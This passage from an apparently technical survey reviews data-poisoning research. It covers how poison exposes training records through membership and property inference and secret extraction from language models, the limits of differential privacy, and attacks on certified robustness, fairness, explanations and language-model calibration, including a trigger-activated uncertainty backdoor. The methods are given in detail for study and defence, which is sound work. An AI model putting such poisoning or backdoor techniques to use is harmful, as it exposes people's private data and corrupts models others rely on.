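In the 2020 experiments, the attack seemed to harm flexible models more. On CIFAR-10, it did 61.6 points of damage to VGG-16 but only 32.7 to a small convolutional network. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested this directly with 1,626 poisoning runs. They used networks of several sizes on UCI Adult, four versions of the language model BERT to classify online comments as toxic or not, and three ResNets on celebrity portraits. Their attacker flips the labels of existing examples instead of adding new ones, so α = 2 means that two thirds of the group's labels are wrong.

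They start from a looser version of the locally dependent learner, called *δ-local*, whose predictions for any one input differ by at most δ, in probability, from its predictions across the input's group. With δ = 0, flipping more than half the labels in any group changes the prediction for the whole group. Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models have a smaller δ because they can memorise each group separately. A small model has to draw a simpler boundary, and unpoisoned examples from neighbouring groups help to keep that boundary from shifting.

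The largest model suffered more average damage than the smallest in nearly every comparison:

| Dataset | Extra damage to the largest model, α = 1 | Extra damage to the largest model, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | 82% | 89% |
| Online comments | 27% | 45% |
| Celebrity portraits | 0% | 22% |

The damage depended strongly on group size, which the averages don't show. In the two larger datasets, the smallest groups lost little accuracy, an average of 4 points for comments and 9 for portraits. Large groups lost about the same amount in all models. Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. For example, on a group of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, BERT Tiny lost 2 points of accuracy and BERT Medium lost 82.

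The resistance of small groups seems to contradict the 2020 results, in which a few dozen poisoned examples could do great harm. A likely explanation is that the most harmful of those attacks targeted clusters that the network already treated as alike, whereas Gupta and colleagues defined groups only by human annotations. A network may not treat 200 portraits with the same hair colour and skin tone as a group, in which case it memorises the wrong labels one by one and still classifies new portraits correctly.

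Using a smaller model is also an unattractive defence, because a model too simple to learn false labels for a rare group may also fail to learn the true ones. Gupta and colleagues cite theoretical work by Vitaly Feldman showing that models must memorise rare examples to classify rare groups well.

Their largest models are tiny by current standards, and evidence from bigger ones is mixed. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poison affected a single task, such as writing a poem from a title, and the attacker wanted the model to insert a chosen word or name, not to make errors. They found no consistent relationship between size and attack success overall, but within families the larger model was usually more vulnerable. Average success rose from 30.1% to 52.2% between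 the 3-billion and 14-billion versions of Qwen-2, then fell to 47.6% at 32 billion. The larger Gemma-2 model, however, resisted the attack slightly better than the smaller one. Differences between families may therefore hide a modest effect of size, but the design of the poison mattered more in their tests.

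## Making a model leak other people's training data

Some poisoners want to learn about the records that other people contributed to a training set. If several hospitals pool their data to train a model, one of them could add false records that make it easier to find out whether a certain person was a patient at another. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) describes an attack of this kind that reveals statistics about a whole dataset, although Cinà and colleagues knew of no such attack in 2022. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) shows how to expose individual records.

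### Testing whether a record was in the training data

*Membership inference* means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If everyone in a medical dataset has the same disease, learning that somebody is in it reveals their diagnosis.

An attacker can infer whether a record was in the training set because training lowers a model's loss on the examples it uses, so the loss tends to be lower on those records than on new ones. But a single cut-off for all records works badly, since a clear photograph of a ship has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, and a confusing one may have a high loss in both cases.

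Tramèr and colleagues therefore use a test that sets a separate standard for each record. The attacker trains *shadow models*, which are imitations of the victim's model, on similar data and includes the target record (x, y) in the training sets of half of them. For each shadow model, the attacker notes the probability p that it gives to the correct label y and converts it to φ = log(p/(1−p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. The attacker then fits one normal distribution to the scores of the models that trained on the record and another to the scores of those that did not. Finally, the attacker takes the real model's score φ and computes the likelihood ratio

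$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal{N}(\varphi;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\varphi;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

A large Λ means the score is much more likely if the record was in the training set than if it was not. The attacker chooses a threshold and calls the record a member if Λ is above it. The *true-positive rate* is the share of members that the test identifies, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of non-members that it calls members.

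### Why mislabelled copies give a record away

To help the test, the attacker needs the target record's presence in the victim's data to make as much difference to the model as possible. Adding more copies of the record backfires, because the model would memorise them whether or not the victim's data also contained the record.

The idea is easiest to see with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the most common label among the k training examples closest to it. Suppose k is 5 and the target is a picture of a ship. The attacker adds four copies of the picture, two labelled "ship" and two labelled "frog", plus a slightly altered copy labelled "frog". If the victim's data doesn't contain the picture, its five nearest neighbours are the attacker's, and "frog" wins by three to two. If the victim's data does contain the picture, that record, labelled "ship", displaces the altered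 copy, and "ship" wins by three to two. The attacker can therefore find out whether the picture is in the victim's data by having the classifier label it.

Neural networks don't allow such an exact tie, but adding several copies with the same wrong label has a similar effect. A network trained only on the copies becomes confident that the ship is a frog, so the real record has a strong influence if it is also in the training data. With the usual classification loss, the gradient for the correct label's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. This is 0.0001 when the network is 99.99% sure that the picture shows a ship, but 0.99 when its confidence has dropped to 1%. Unlearnable examples do the opposite by making the loss so small that an image has hardly any influence.

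Tramèr and colleagues measured how confident networks were in the correct label for one picture of a ship. Without poison, confidence was 99.99–100% for networks that had trained on the picture and 99.98–100% for those that had not. After the attackers added 16 mislabelled copies, the ranges were 0.4–28.5% and 0–2.4%, so any confidence above 2.4% showed that a network had trained on the picture.

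The copies must all carry the same wrong label. When the researchers gave each copy a different wrong label, the test did worse at low false-positive rates than with no poison. The network then spread its confidence over many classes, and the real record had little effect.

### Results for photographs and census records

In the main experiment, the researchers targeted 250 random CIFAR-10 photographs and trained 128 networks, each on half of the dataset. Each network in turn was the victim, with the others used as shadow models. Adding eight mislabelled copies of a photograph, or about 0.03% of the training set, raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The researchers repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

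They also tried *attribute inference*, in which the attacker knows most of a record and wants to fill in the rest. The attacker knew everything in a person's UCI Adult census record except their gender, and added copies of both possible versions to the training data, all with the wrong income label. This gave both versions a high loss, and the real record then noticeably lowered the loss on the version that matched it.

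In a third experiment, the attacker supplied half the training data and wanted to expose all the records in the other half. One hospital could be in this position if it trained a model with another. The attacker gave ordinary CIFAR-10 images all the same label, which made images from the other nine classes in the other half look like outliers.

| Attack | Poison | True positives at 0.1% false positives, without → with poison | False positives at 50% true positives, without → with poison |
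|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, CIFAR-10 | Up to 16 copies per target | 7% → 59% | 24% → 0.05% |
| Membership, CIFAR-100 | Up to 16 copies per target | 22% → 69% | 2.5% → 0.025% |
| Gender, UCI Adult | 16 copies per target | 1% → 30% | 39% → 1.2% |
| Membership of all honest records, CIFAR-10 | Half the training set | 9% → 16% | 24% → 3% |

The false-positive rate matters because most people an attacker might ask about are not in the dataset. Suppose the attacker initially sees a 1% chance that a certain patient is in it. With a test that finds 50% of members and wrongly flags 24% of non-members, a positive result raises that chance to only about 2%. With a second test that finds just as many members but wrongly flags 0.05% of non-members, a positive result raises it to 91%. The two tests differ much less in average accuracy. On an equal mix of members and non-members, the first would be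 right 63% of the time and the second 75%.

Without poison, the attribute attack did worse than predicting gender from the other facts in the record and patterns in other people's data. It did better only with four or more poisoned copies. The comparison is useful because a correct guess about someone doesn't prove that the model leaked anything.

Poisoning puts typical people's records at much greater risk of membership inference, which ordinarily threatens unusual records most. For the 5% of CIFAR-10 photographs that were hardest to identify, adding four mislabelled copies of each raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. Poisoning also reduces the computation the attack needs. With 16 copies, an attack that used a single cut-off for all photographs and no shadow models also found 43% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

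The targeted attack requires the attacker to already have the record, or something close to it. Using a similar-looking image reduced the true-positive rate by a factor of less than 1.6. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, but the attackers were targeting 250 photographs at once and had added up to 4,000 mislabelled images. An attack on one person would need only a few mislabelled images.

The hospitals could protect themselves with secure multi-party computation, cryptographic methods that let them train a joint model without showing each other their data. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this would not prevent the attack. The methods hide everything except the finished model, and the attacker follows every step of the procedure honestly, then learns from that model.

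### Extracting a secret number from a language model

Text has no labels to falsify, so the researchers adapted the attack to language models by falsifying the text that follows a known passage. They trained small versions of GPT-2 on about three million tokens of Wikipedia text, with an added passage of 125 tokens followed by a random six-digit number. The attacker knows the passage and wants to learn the number. The poison consists of many copies of the passage, each followed by zeros. The model then assigns a very low probability to every other continuation, so the one real example has more influence on it.

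The attacker ranks all million possible numbers by how likely the model finds them. *Exposure* measures how far up the list the real number is:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(1{,}000{,}000)-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses the attacker needs, and the maximum exposure is about 20 bits. Numbers such as 123456 rank high in the raw rankings because any language model gives them a high probability. An attacker with shadow models corrects for this by subtracting the shadow models' average log-probability for each number from the target model's.

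| Attack | Average exposure |
|---|---|
| No poison, no shadow models | 3.1 bits |
| Poison, no shadow models | 7.3 bits |
| Shadow models, no poison | 7.4 bits |
| Shadow models and 64 poisoned passages | 9.2 bits |
| The same, and the attacker also chooses the passage before the number | 11.4 bits |

In the last case, the attacker needed fewer than 230 guesses for half of the numbers, compared with 9,018 with shadow models and no poison. It is a strong assumption that the attacker can choose the passage, though this might be possible if the attacker designs a form that people fill in, or messages someone just before that person writes down the secret. The attack worked best with passages that were hard for the model to predict, such as random tokens. The poison helped as long as the attacker knew at least the last eight tokens before the number, or about six English words.

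### Learning a property of the whole dataset

A company that trains a spam filter jointly with its competitors might want to know how many of their emails have a negative tone, even if it may not care about any single email. Many negative emails could suggest that business is going badly. Chase and colleagues call inferring this kind of aggregate information *property inference*. Their attacker takes examples that have the property and gives them all the same label, say 1.

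Let p be the share of the training set that is poison and t the share of honest examples that have the property. Take an input with the property whose label would be 1 with probability q in honest data. In the poisoned data, that probability becomes

$$\tilde q=\frac{p+t(1-p)\,q}{p+t(1-p)}$$

The rarer the property, the more the poison raises this probability, just as attack messages in SpamBayes had the most effect on rare words. Suppose 10% of the data is poison and the attacker wants to know whether t is 30% or 70%. For an ambiguous input with q = 0.4, the poisoned probability is 0.56 if t is 30% and 0.48 if t is 70%, so a good classifier will output 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The attacker needs only the classifier's outputs for a set of ambiguous inputs, and uses several hundred shadow models to learn which outputs are most informative.

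With 9–10% of the training data poisoned, the attack correctly identified over 90% of the time whether 5% or 10% of emails in the Enron collection had a negative tone, and whether 40% or 60% of people in a set of census records were women. It also worked for a random yes-or-no feature, unrelated to the classifier's task, that the researchers had added to the data. An earlier attack that used no poison but had access to all of the model's parameters did barely better than guessing on that feature.

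These attackers only had to choose between two given values, so random guessing would be right half the time. The training sets had only 1,000 or 2,000 examples. Too much poison made the attack less accurate because it obscured the unpoisoned data the attacker was trying to measure. In *SNAP*, Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues (2022) report higher success with less poison and extend the method to estimating the exact share.

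### Secrets the attacker has never seen

In *Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024), an attacker with only a vague idea of how users' data is laid out adds a few dozen harmless-looking sentences to the training data. These prime the model to memorise secrets of a certain kind, such as credit card numbers. The attack extracted secrets at least 10% of the time, and sometimes 50%. An earlier version, *Teach GPT to Phish*, describes the poisoning as "blind" because the attacker doesn't know the secret that the model will learn to associate with a prompt. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) summarises the result as showing that poison in pretraining data increases the leakage of personal information that the model is trained on only later, during fine-tuning.

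*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) surrounds a secret in the training data with decoys. If the data contains "SSN number for Alice is" and then her social security number, the attacker adds the same words followed by random numbers. The attacker wants the model to assign the decoys a low probability, so that the real number stands out. Training on the decoys would normally make them more likely, so the attacker puts a few optimised tokens in front of each one. These tokens make the decoy's gradient point roughly in the direction that raises the loss on the decoy, a technique borrowed from *Witches' Brew*.

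The researchers used 100 decoys for each of 100 secrets. GPT-2 Small then gave the correct number a probability above 50% for 57 of the secrets, compared with none before the attack. Three Llama models did so for 98 to 100 of them. But the conditions favoured the attacker. The models went through the data 20 times, which encourages memorisation, and the attacker had a stand-in model of the same design. The attack also depended on the number of decoys. In a test on one secret, 50 had little effect and 500 worked less well than 100.

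Furukawa and Oprea consider a company that fine-tunes a model on questions and answers from its users. Their attacker wants the other users' questions, to rebuild a valuable dataset. The attacker submits ordinary questions and answers, each with a second exchange. In the second exchange, the prompt asks for a question on some topic, such as matrices, and the response is the attacker's own question. The model learns to respond to such prompts with questions from its training data, including other users' questions.

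Without poisoning, an attacker could recover 2.4% of other users' mathematics questions almost word for word from Qwen2.5-14B. Adding 50 poisoned examples to 5,040 honest ones raised that share to 8.8%. The effect varied a good deal, and for a smaller Qwen model and another dataset, 100 poisoned examples raised the share only from 1.2% to 1.3%. Training the model only on the answers, not the questions, reduced the leakage. Filtering helped little because the poison looked like normal contributions. The filter with the best balance of hits and false alarms caught 39% of the poison, and most filters caught none.

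An attacker can also tamper with a pretrained model and wait for someone to fine-tune it on private data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such "privacy backdoors", which alter the model's parameters directly, without poisoned training data.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

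$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Here δ is a very small number. The inequality has to hold for every such pair of datasets, including those in which an attacker chose all the other records. Poisoning therefore can't push the leakage about one record above the limit, though it may push it closer. If S is the set of models for which the attacker's test says "member", the inequality becomes a limit on membership inference:

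$$\text{true-positive rate}\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false-positive rate}+\delta$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and ε = 1, an attacker can identify at most about 0.27% of members, however much poison they add. At ε = 10 the limit is above 100%, so it doesn't rule out even the 59% in *Truth Serum*. A model may still leak far less than the limit allows.

Developers usually obtain the guarantee by shrinking any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length C and adding random noise to every training step:

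$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{|B|}\Big(\sum_{i\in B} g_i\cdot\min\big(1,\,C/\|g_i\|\big)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big)$$

This also weakens the influence of clean examples, as the loss of accuracy in the *Witches' Brew* experiments showed. In Al Mamun's experiments, GPT-2 Small had a validation loss of about 4.8 at ε = 10, compared with 0.7 when there was almost no noise. Tramèr and colleagues tried a simpler method that only caps the loss on each example and gives no formal guarantee. A moderate cap weakened their targeted attack but left ordinary membership inference effective. A very strict cap reduced ordinary inference almost to chance, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, and poisoning could still triple the attack's success.

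Al Mamun and colleagues' results don't support their claim to get round differential privacy by searching for the number whose loss is unusually low compared with similar numbers. The search ranked the secret first only in models for which ε was infinite, so there was no privacy guarantee to get round. At ε = 10 the secret was in the top 100, but its score was lower than the decoys' average. The experiment does show that a developer who adds too little noise gets no real protection.

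The guarantee also covers only one record at a time, so it is weaker for a person with several. Chase and colleagues note that it doesn't protect against property inference, because a property such as the share of women in a dataset doesn't depend on any single record.

### Whether privacy is a separate goal

Tramèr and colleagues compare their attack to older ones in cryptography, in which someone who can alter an encrypted message uses that ability to read it. On this view, poisoning attacks the integrity of the data and thereby breaks its privacy. The mislabelled copies also make the network misclassify the target, much as a targeted attack with false labels would.

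But an attacker who aimed only for that error could choose the wrong poison. Copies with several different wrong labels also lower the network's confidence in the correct one, yet they hide the record instead of exposing it. The objective J has a different form as well. For the other attackers, J measures how useful one trained model is. A privacy attacker needs a difference between two, the model that results when the target record z is in the data and the one that results when it isn't:

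$$J(P)=\text{true-positive rate of the best test between }\theta^*(P\cup\{z\})\text{ and }\theta^*(P)$$

at a fixed low false-positive rate. (The honest data is the same in both cases, so the formula leaves it out.) The same formula with the sign reversed describes a poisoner who wants membership tests to fail, which is the subject of *What Really is a Member?* (2025).

Violating privacy is therefore better treated as a separate goal, with wrong answers as one possible way to achieve it. Furukawa and Oprea's attack doesn't need wrong answers. Their poison consists of reasonable questions and answers, and it had only a limited effect on how well the models did their task. A backdoor that makes a chatbot repeat its user's prompt also violates privacy, though it exposes the current conversation rather than the training data.

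## Attacks on robustness, calibration, fairness and explanations

A model's users may need its answers to stay the same when someone slightly alters an input, its confidence to match how often it is right, its decisions to favour no group of people over another, and explanations of those decisions to be trustworthy. Accuracy measures none of these properties, so a poisoner can damage one of them while accuracy falls a little, stays the same or even rises.

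A classifier's accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary each test input falls. An attacker who moves the boundary close to many inputs without crossing them leaves accuracy unchanged, but much smaller changes to those inputs are now enough to flip the classifier's answer.

### Shrinking a guarantee of robustness

Randomized smoothing is a way to guarantee that small alterations won't change a classifier's answer. The developer adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy with an ordinary classifier f and takes the most frequent answer:

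$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)$$

If the most frequent answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the smoothed classifier g gives the same answer to every input within a distance r of x, where

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the distance is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this *certified radius* is 0.58. If p_A falls to 0.6 and p_B rises to 0.4, the answer stays the same but the radius shrinks to 0.06.

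*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that shrinks the certified radius for one class of images, such as ships. This is poisoning in the strict sense because the attacker makes barely visible changes to training images. The labels stay correct.

An attack designed to lower accuracy had little effect when the developer trained on noisy images, as developers usually do before smoothing. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 ships only from 88.8% to 88.4%, compared with a fall from 92.7% to 0.4% under ordinary training. Mehra and colleagues therefore put the average certified radius in the attacker's objective J and a robust training method in the lower level of the problem. They computed the gradient much as the TGDA attack on neural networks does.

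A one-dimensional example shows which way an attacker should move the training images. Suppose the ships have an average value of 0.2, another class has an average of 0.8, and a linear classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, at 0.5. The certified radius of a correctly classified point is then its distance from the boundary. If the attacker lowers the value of every training ship by 0.1, the two classes look easier to separate in the training data, but the boundary moves to 0.45. The unaltered test ships that are still classified correctly then have a certified radius 0.05 smaller than before. Altering half the training ships by the same amount would move the boundary half as far.

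The experiments used three robust training methods. The table gives results for handwritten 8s in MNIST with σ = 0.5 and for CIFAR-10 ships with σ = 0.25:

| Images | Training method | Average radius, clean → poisoned | Correctly classified, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 8s | Random noise | 1.48 → 0.73 | 99.2% → 90.7% |
| MNIST 8s | MACER | 1.48 → 0.69 | 98.6% → 84.4% |
| MNIST 8s | SmoothAdv | 1.41 → 1.04 | 99.2% → 93.8% |
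| CIFAR-10 ships | Random noise | 0.52 → 0.06 | 85.8% → 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 ships | MACER | 0.59 → 0.38 | 83.8% → 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10 ships | SmoothAdv | 0.50 → 0.27 | 78.8% → 55.8% |

The most dramatic result, for ships and random noise, is a poor example of hidden damage because the classifier got most ships wrong. Those errors also lowered the average radius, since a misclassified image counts as having a radius of zero. But the radius also shrank for images that the classifier still got right. Dividing the average radius by the share of correct answers shows that it fell from about 0.61 to 0.22 for ships, and from 1.49 to 0.81 for 8s. The 8s are better evidence for an attack that leaves overall accuracy nearly unchanged, since a loss of 8.5 points in one of ten classes lowers it by less than a point.

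The classifiers also became easier to fool in practice. With random-noise training, the average change needed to make the smoothed classifier misclassify an image of a ship fell from 1.75 to 0.13. The poison worked against deeper networks than the one the attackers had used. But all the experiments used small images, and Mehra and colleagues left out ImageNet because the attack would have needed too much computation.

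### Raising accuracy while weakening adversarial training

Adversarial training offers no such guarantee, but it is one of the most popular ways to make a classifier robust, and it can also overcome unlearnable examples. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes training images that leave an adversarially trained classifier accurate but easy to fool.

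The paper explains the attack with an artificial dataset whose labels are +1 or −1. One feature of each input is strongly related to the label. Many others are weakly related to it, with an average value of, say, 0.01 in the direction of the label. Thousands of these weak features together predict the label well, but someone who shifts each by 0.02 changes the average to −0.01, so they point to the wrong label. Adversarial training applies such shifts during training, so the classifier learns to ignore the weak features.

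The poisoner shifts every weak feature in the training data by 0.02 towards the correct label, which raises the average from 0.01 to 0.03. The developer then shifts the features back by 0.02 during training, but their average is still positive, at 0.01, so the classifier relies on them. In clean test data the average is only 0.01, and a shift of 0.02 away from the correct label changes it to −0.01. With 30,000 weak features and moderate noise, this classifier would be right less than 1% of the time against such shifts, while one that ignored the weak features would be right over 99% of the time.

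For real images, the poisoner changes each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels in whatever way makes the image easiest for a slightly robust network to classify. Huang's unlearnable noise also makes images easy to classify, but had almost no effect on robustness in the same test. Tao and colleagues measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard collection of evasion attacks:

| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered images, clean → poisoned | Accuracy under AutoAttack, clean → poisoned |
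|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% → 88.1% | 47.0% → 35.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.0% → 96.1% | 50.5% → 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.2% → 62.2% | 24.3% → 18.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 49.3% → 55.9% | 18.5% → 12.5% |

A developer who compared only ordinary accuracy would prefer the poisoned data. The rise in ordinary accuracy makes sense because the weak features help with unaltered images, and adversarial training normally gives them up for robustness.

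The attack needs control of nearly the whole dataset. When the poisoner altered 20% of the CIFAR-10 images, accuracy under a weaker test attack was 50.6%, the same as with clean data. It fell to 43.7% when 80% were altered and 41.5% when 90% were. Even at 90%, discarding the poisoned images would have made accuracy worse, because training on the clean tenth alone gave only 30.7%. The most likely attacker is therefore an organisation that publishes its own data. Tao and colleagues suggest one that must release data for others to assess but doesn't want competitors to build a robust model from it.

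The developer also has a fairly simple defence, which is to allow larger changes during adversarial training. In theory, a limit twice the poisoner's is always enough, because any slightly altered test image is then within that limit of the poisoned version of the same image. On CIFAR-10, raising the limit from 8 brightness levels to 14 increased accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.6%, slightly above the clean figure. It also removed the accuracy that the poison had added on unaltered images, which fell to 80.0%.

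### Making a model's confidence meaningless

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. The tester sorts n answers into groups B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

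Suppose a model answers 60 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, then answers 40 more with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right. Accuracy is 0.8 in the first group, 0.1 below the confidence, and 0.6 in the second, equal to the confidence. The calibration error is the average gap weighted by group size, 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. If a poisoner keeps all 100 answers the same but lowers the confidence of each to 0.2, accuracy is still 72% but the calibration error rises to 0.52.

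Calibration error can also miss damage. If the model gave every answer a confidence of 0.72, the error would be zero, but nobody could use the confidence to tell which answers to check.

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, planted a backdoor that makes language models unsure of their answers to multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 2,000 questions, half of which contained a trigger. Each question had six options. The training loss had two parts:

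$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,P(x\oplus t)\big)+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{answer}}$$

U gives all six options the same probability, and P(x⊕t) is the model's distribution over the options when the question contains the trigger. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is zero when the two distributions are identical, so the first part pushes the options towards equal probability. The second part is ordinary training on the answers the model gave before the attack, meant to keep its original choice slightly ahead of the others. The attacker wants users to distrust answers that are often correct.

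The attack worked on 100% of test questions for three models and 97.2% for the fourth, Yi-34B, when the trigger was a short string of text. Changing "Answer:" to "The answer is" at the end of the prompt also worked as a trigger, as did rewriting the prompt in Shakespearean style. In Mistral-7B, the backdoor's success rate fell to 76.8% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 57.2% on medical questions. Fine-tuning Mistral on another 2,000 clean examples did not reduce the original attack's success.

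These percentages don't measure the size of the effect, because Zeng and colleagues counted any increase in uncertainty as a success, however small. They measured the spread of the probabilities and the number of plausible options, not calibration error. Greater uncertainty worsens the calibration of a well-calibrated model but could improve that of an overconfident one.

The attack also goes beyond strict data poisoning, because the attacker chooses the training loss as well as the data. It suits an attacker who publishes a tampered model better than one who slips text into another developer's dataset. An attacker who controls only data might get a similar result by adding questions that contain the trigger and spreading their answers almost evenly over the options, since ordinary training moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. But most of those answers would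 be wrong, which would make the poison easier to find.

### Prediction sets that are too small or too large

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The developer keeps some labelled examples, called calibration data, out of training and records the probability the model gives to the right answer for each. With 100 examples and a 90% target, the cut-off is roughly the tenth-lowest of these probabilities. The set for a new input contains every answer to which the model gives at least that probability.

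*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) considers an attacker who can alter up to k of the calibration inputs. If the attacker alters the five lowest-scoring inputs so that they score highly, the former fifteenth-lowest score becomes the new cut-off. The sets get smaller and contain the right answer only about 85% of the time, although the model's probabilities stay the same. The attack corrupts the developer's system, but it is not training-data poisoning because it changes only the data that sets the cut-off.

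*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) also covers attackers who alter the training data. It distinguishes attacks that remove answers from a set, which may leave out the right one, from attacks that add answers, which make the set less useful. Zeng's backdoor enlarges the set, because a model that gives all six options about the same probability will include most of them.

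### Widening the gap between groups

A common test of fairness compares how often a model makes a favourable decision about members of two groups. If ŷ = 1 is the favourable decision, u the disadvantaged group and p the advantaged one, the ratio is

$$D=\frac{\Pr[\hat y=1\mid u]}{\Pr[\hat y=1\mid p]}$$

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule sets 0.8 as the lowest acceptable value of D. Suppose a model screens 1,000 applicants from each group and accepts 500 from the advantaged group and 400 from the disadvantaged one, so D is 0.8. If poisoning makes the model accept 50 more from the first group and 50 fewer from the second, D falls to 350/550, or 0.64. Only 100 of 2,000 decisions have changed, so accuracy can't have fallen by more than five percentage points.

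This goal differs from harming one group's accuracy, because the attacker can also widen the gap through errors in the other group's favour. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, add poison to the training data that maximises

$$J=\sum_{k\in u}\ell(x_k,\,+1)+\lambda\sum_{j\in p}\ell(x_j,\,-1)$$

where ℓ is the classifier's loss on a validation example, and λ corrects for the sizes of the groups. The attacker pretends that the right decision is to accept everyone in the disadvantaged group and refuse everyone in the other, then makes the classifier do as badly as possible by that standard. Biggio had helped to develop the 2012 attack on support vector machines, and the gradient calculation is much the same. The formula has no term for accuracy, so the attacker can only hope that accuracy doesn't fall much.

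The researchers tried the attack on artificial data and on COMPAS, a dataset about 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida. On COMPAS, the model had to predict who would be rearrested within two years. The poison widened the gap between groups and had a more modest effect on accuracy. It widened the gap much more than poison designed only to cause errors. On COMPAS, the model made more mistakes against the disadvantaged group and more in favour of the advantaged one. In the artificial data, people in the disadvantaged group who deserved a favourable decision got it slightly more often, but the gap still widened because the model gave the other group even more undeserved favourable decisions.

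An attacker who didn't know the model or its training data could get similar results by preparing the poison against a stand-in model. But above about 20% poison, this attack became erratic and reduced accuracy so much that a developer would probably notice. Poison made for logistic regression also worked on support vector machines, but had less effect on decision trees and on random forests, which average many trees. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) proposes two more attacks, one of which lets the attacker choose how much accuracy to give up for a wider gap.

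Solans and colleagues tested only small, simple models. This matters less than it would for image recognition, because a table with 18 columns doesn't need a large network. The amount of poison needed is a bigger obstacle, since few outsiders could supply even several per cent of a court's records. An attacker could more easily poison an online survey or a dataset they had helped to collect.

### Misleading an auditor about a model

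Auditors who can't follow a model's calculations often rely on summaries of its behaviour. A *partial dependence plot* shows how a model's average prediction changes with one variable. To plot the effect of age on predicted heart disease, the auditor sets every patient's age to 40, averages the model's predictions, then does the same for 41 and so on. For a variable c and a value z, with N patients in the dataset,

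$$\mathrm{PD}_c(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N f\big(x_i \text{ with variable } c \text{ set to } z\big)$$

The result depends on the other variables in the dataset as well as on the model. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.5 for everyone with normal blood pressure, but among people with high blood pressure it predicts 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women. If half the patients in the dataset have high blood pressure, the plot shows 0.65 for men and 0.35 for women. If only 10% do, it shows 0.53 and 0.47, and sex appears to have almost no effect on the model's predictions.

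Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, manipulate partial dependence plots by changing the dataset that an auditor uses. One of their methods repeatedly adds random noise to a set of altered datasets, swaps columns between them and keeps those whose plots are closest to what the attacker wants. It needs only the model's predictions. A faster method uses gradients, so it works only for models that have them, such as neural networks.

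In a test on a support vector machine that predicted heart disease, changing two variables other than age could make the plot for age slope either up or down. Changing three variables made the average prediction about the same for both sexes, which concealed the model's use of sex. The altered columns still had distributions close to the originals. More complex models were generally easier to misrepresent, while random forests were fairly resistant.

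Baniecki and colleagues say their attack leaves the model unchanged. Because the model never learns from the altered data, this is not data poisoning in the strict sense, despite their paper's title. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless describes it as an attack on training data. The attacker is the model's own developer, and the victim is an auditor who has no access to the original dataset. An auditor with independent data could defeat the attack by redrawing the plot.

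### Making a refusal harder to reverse

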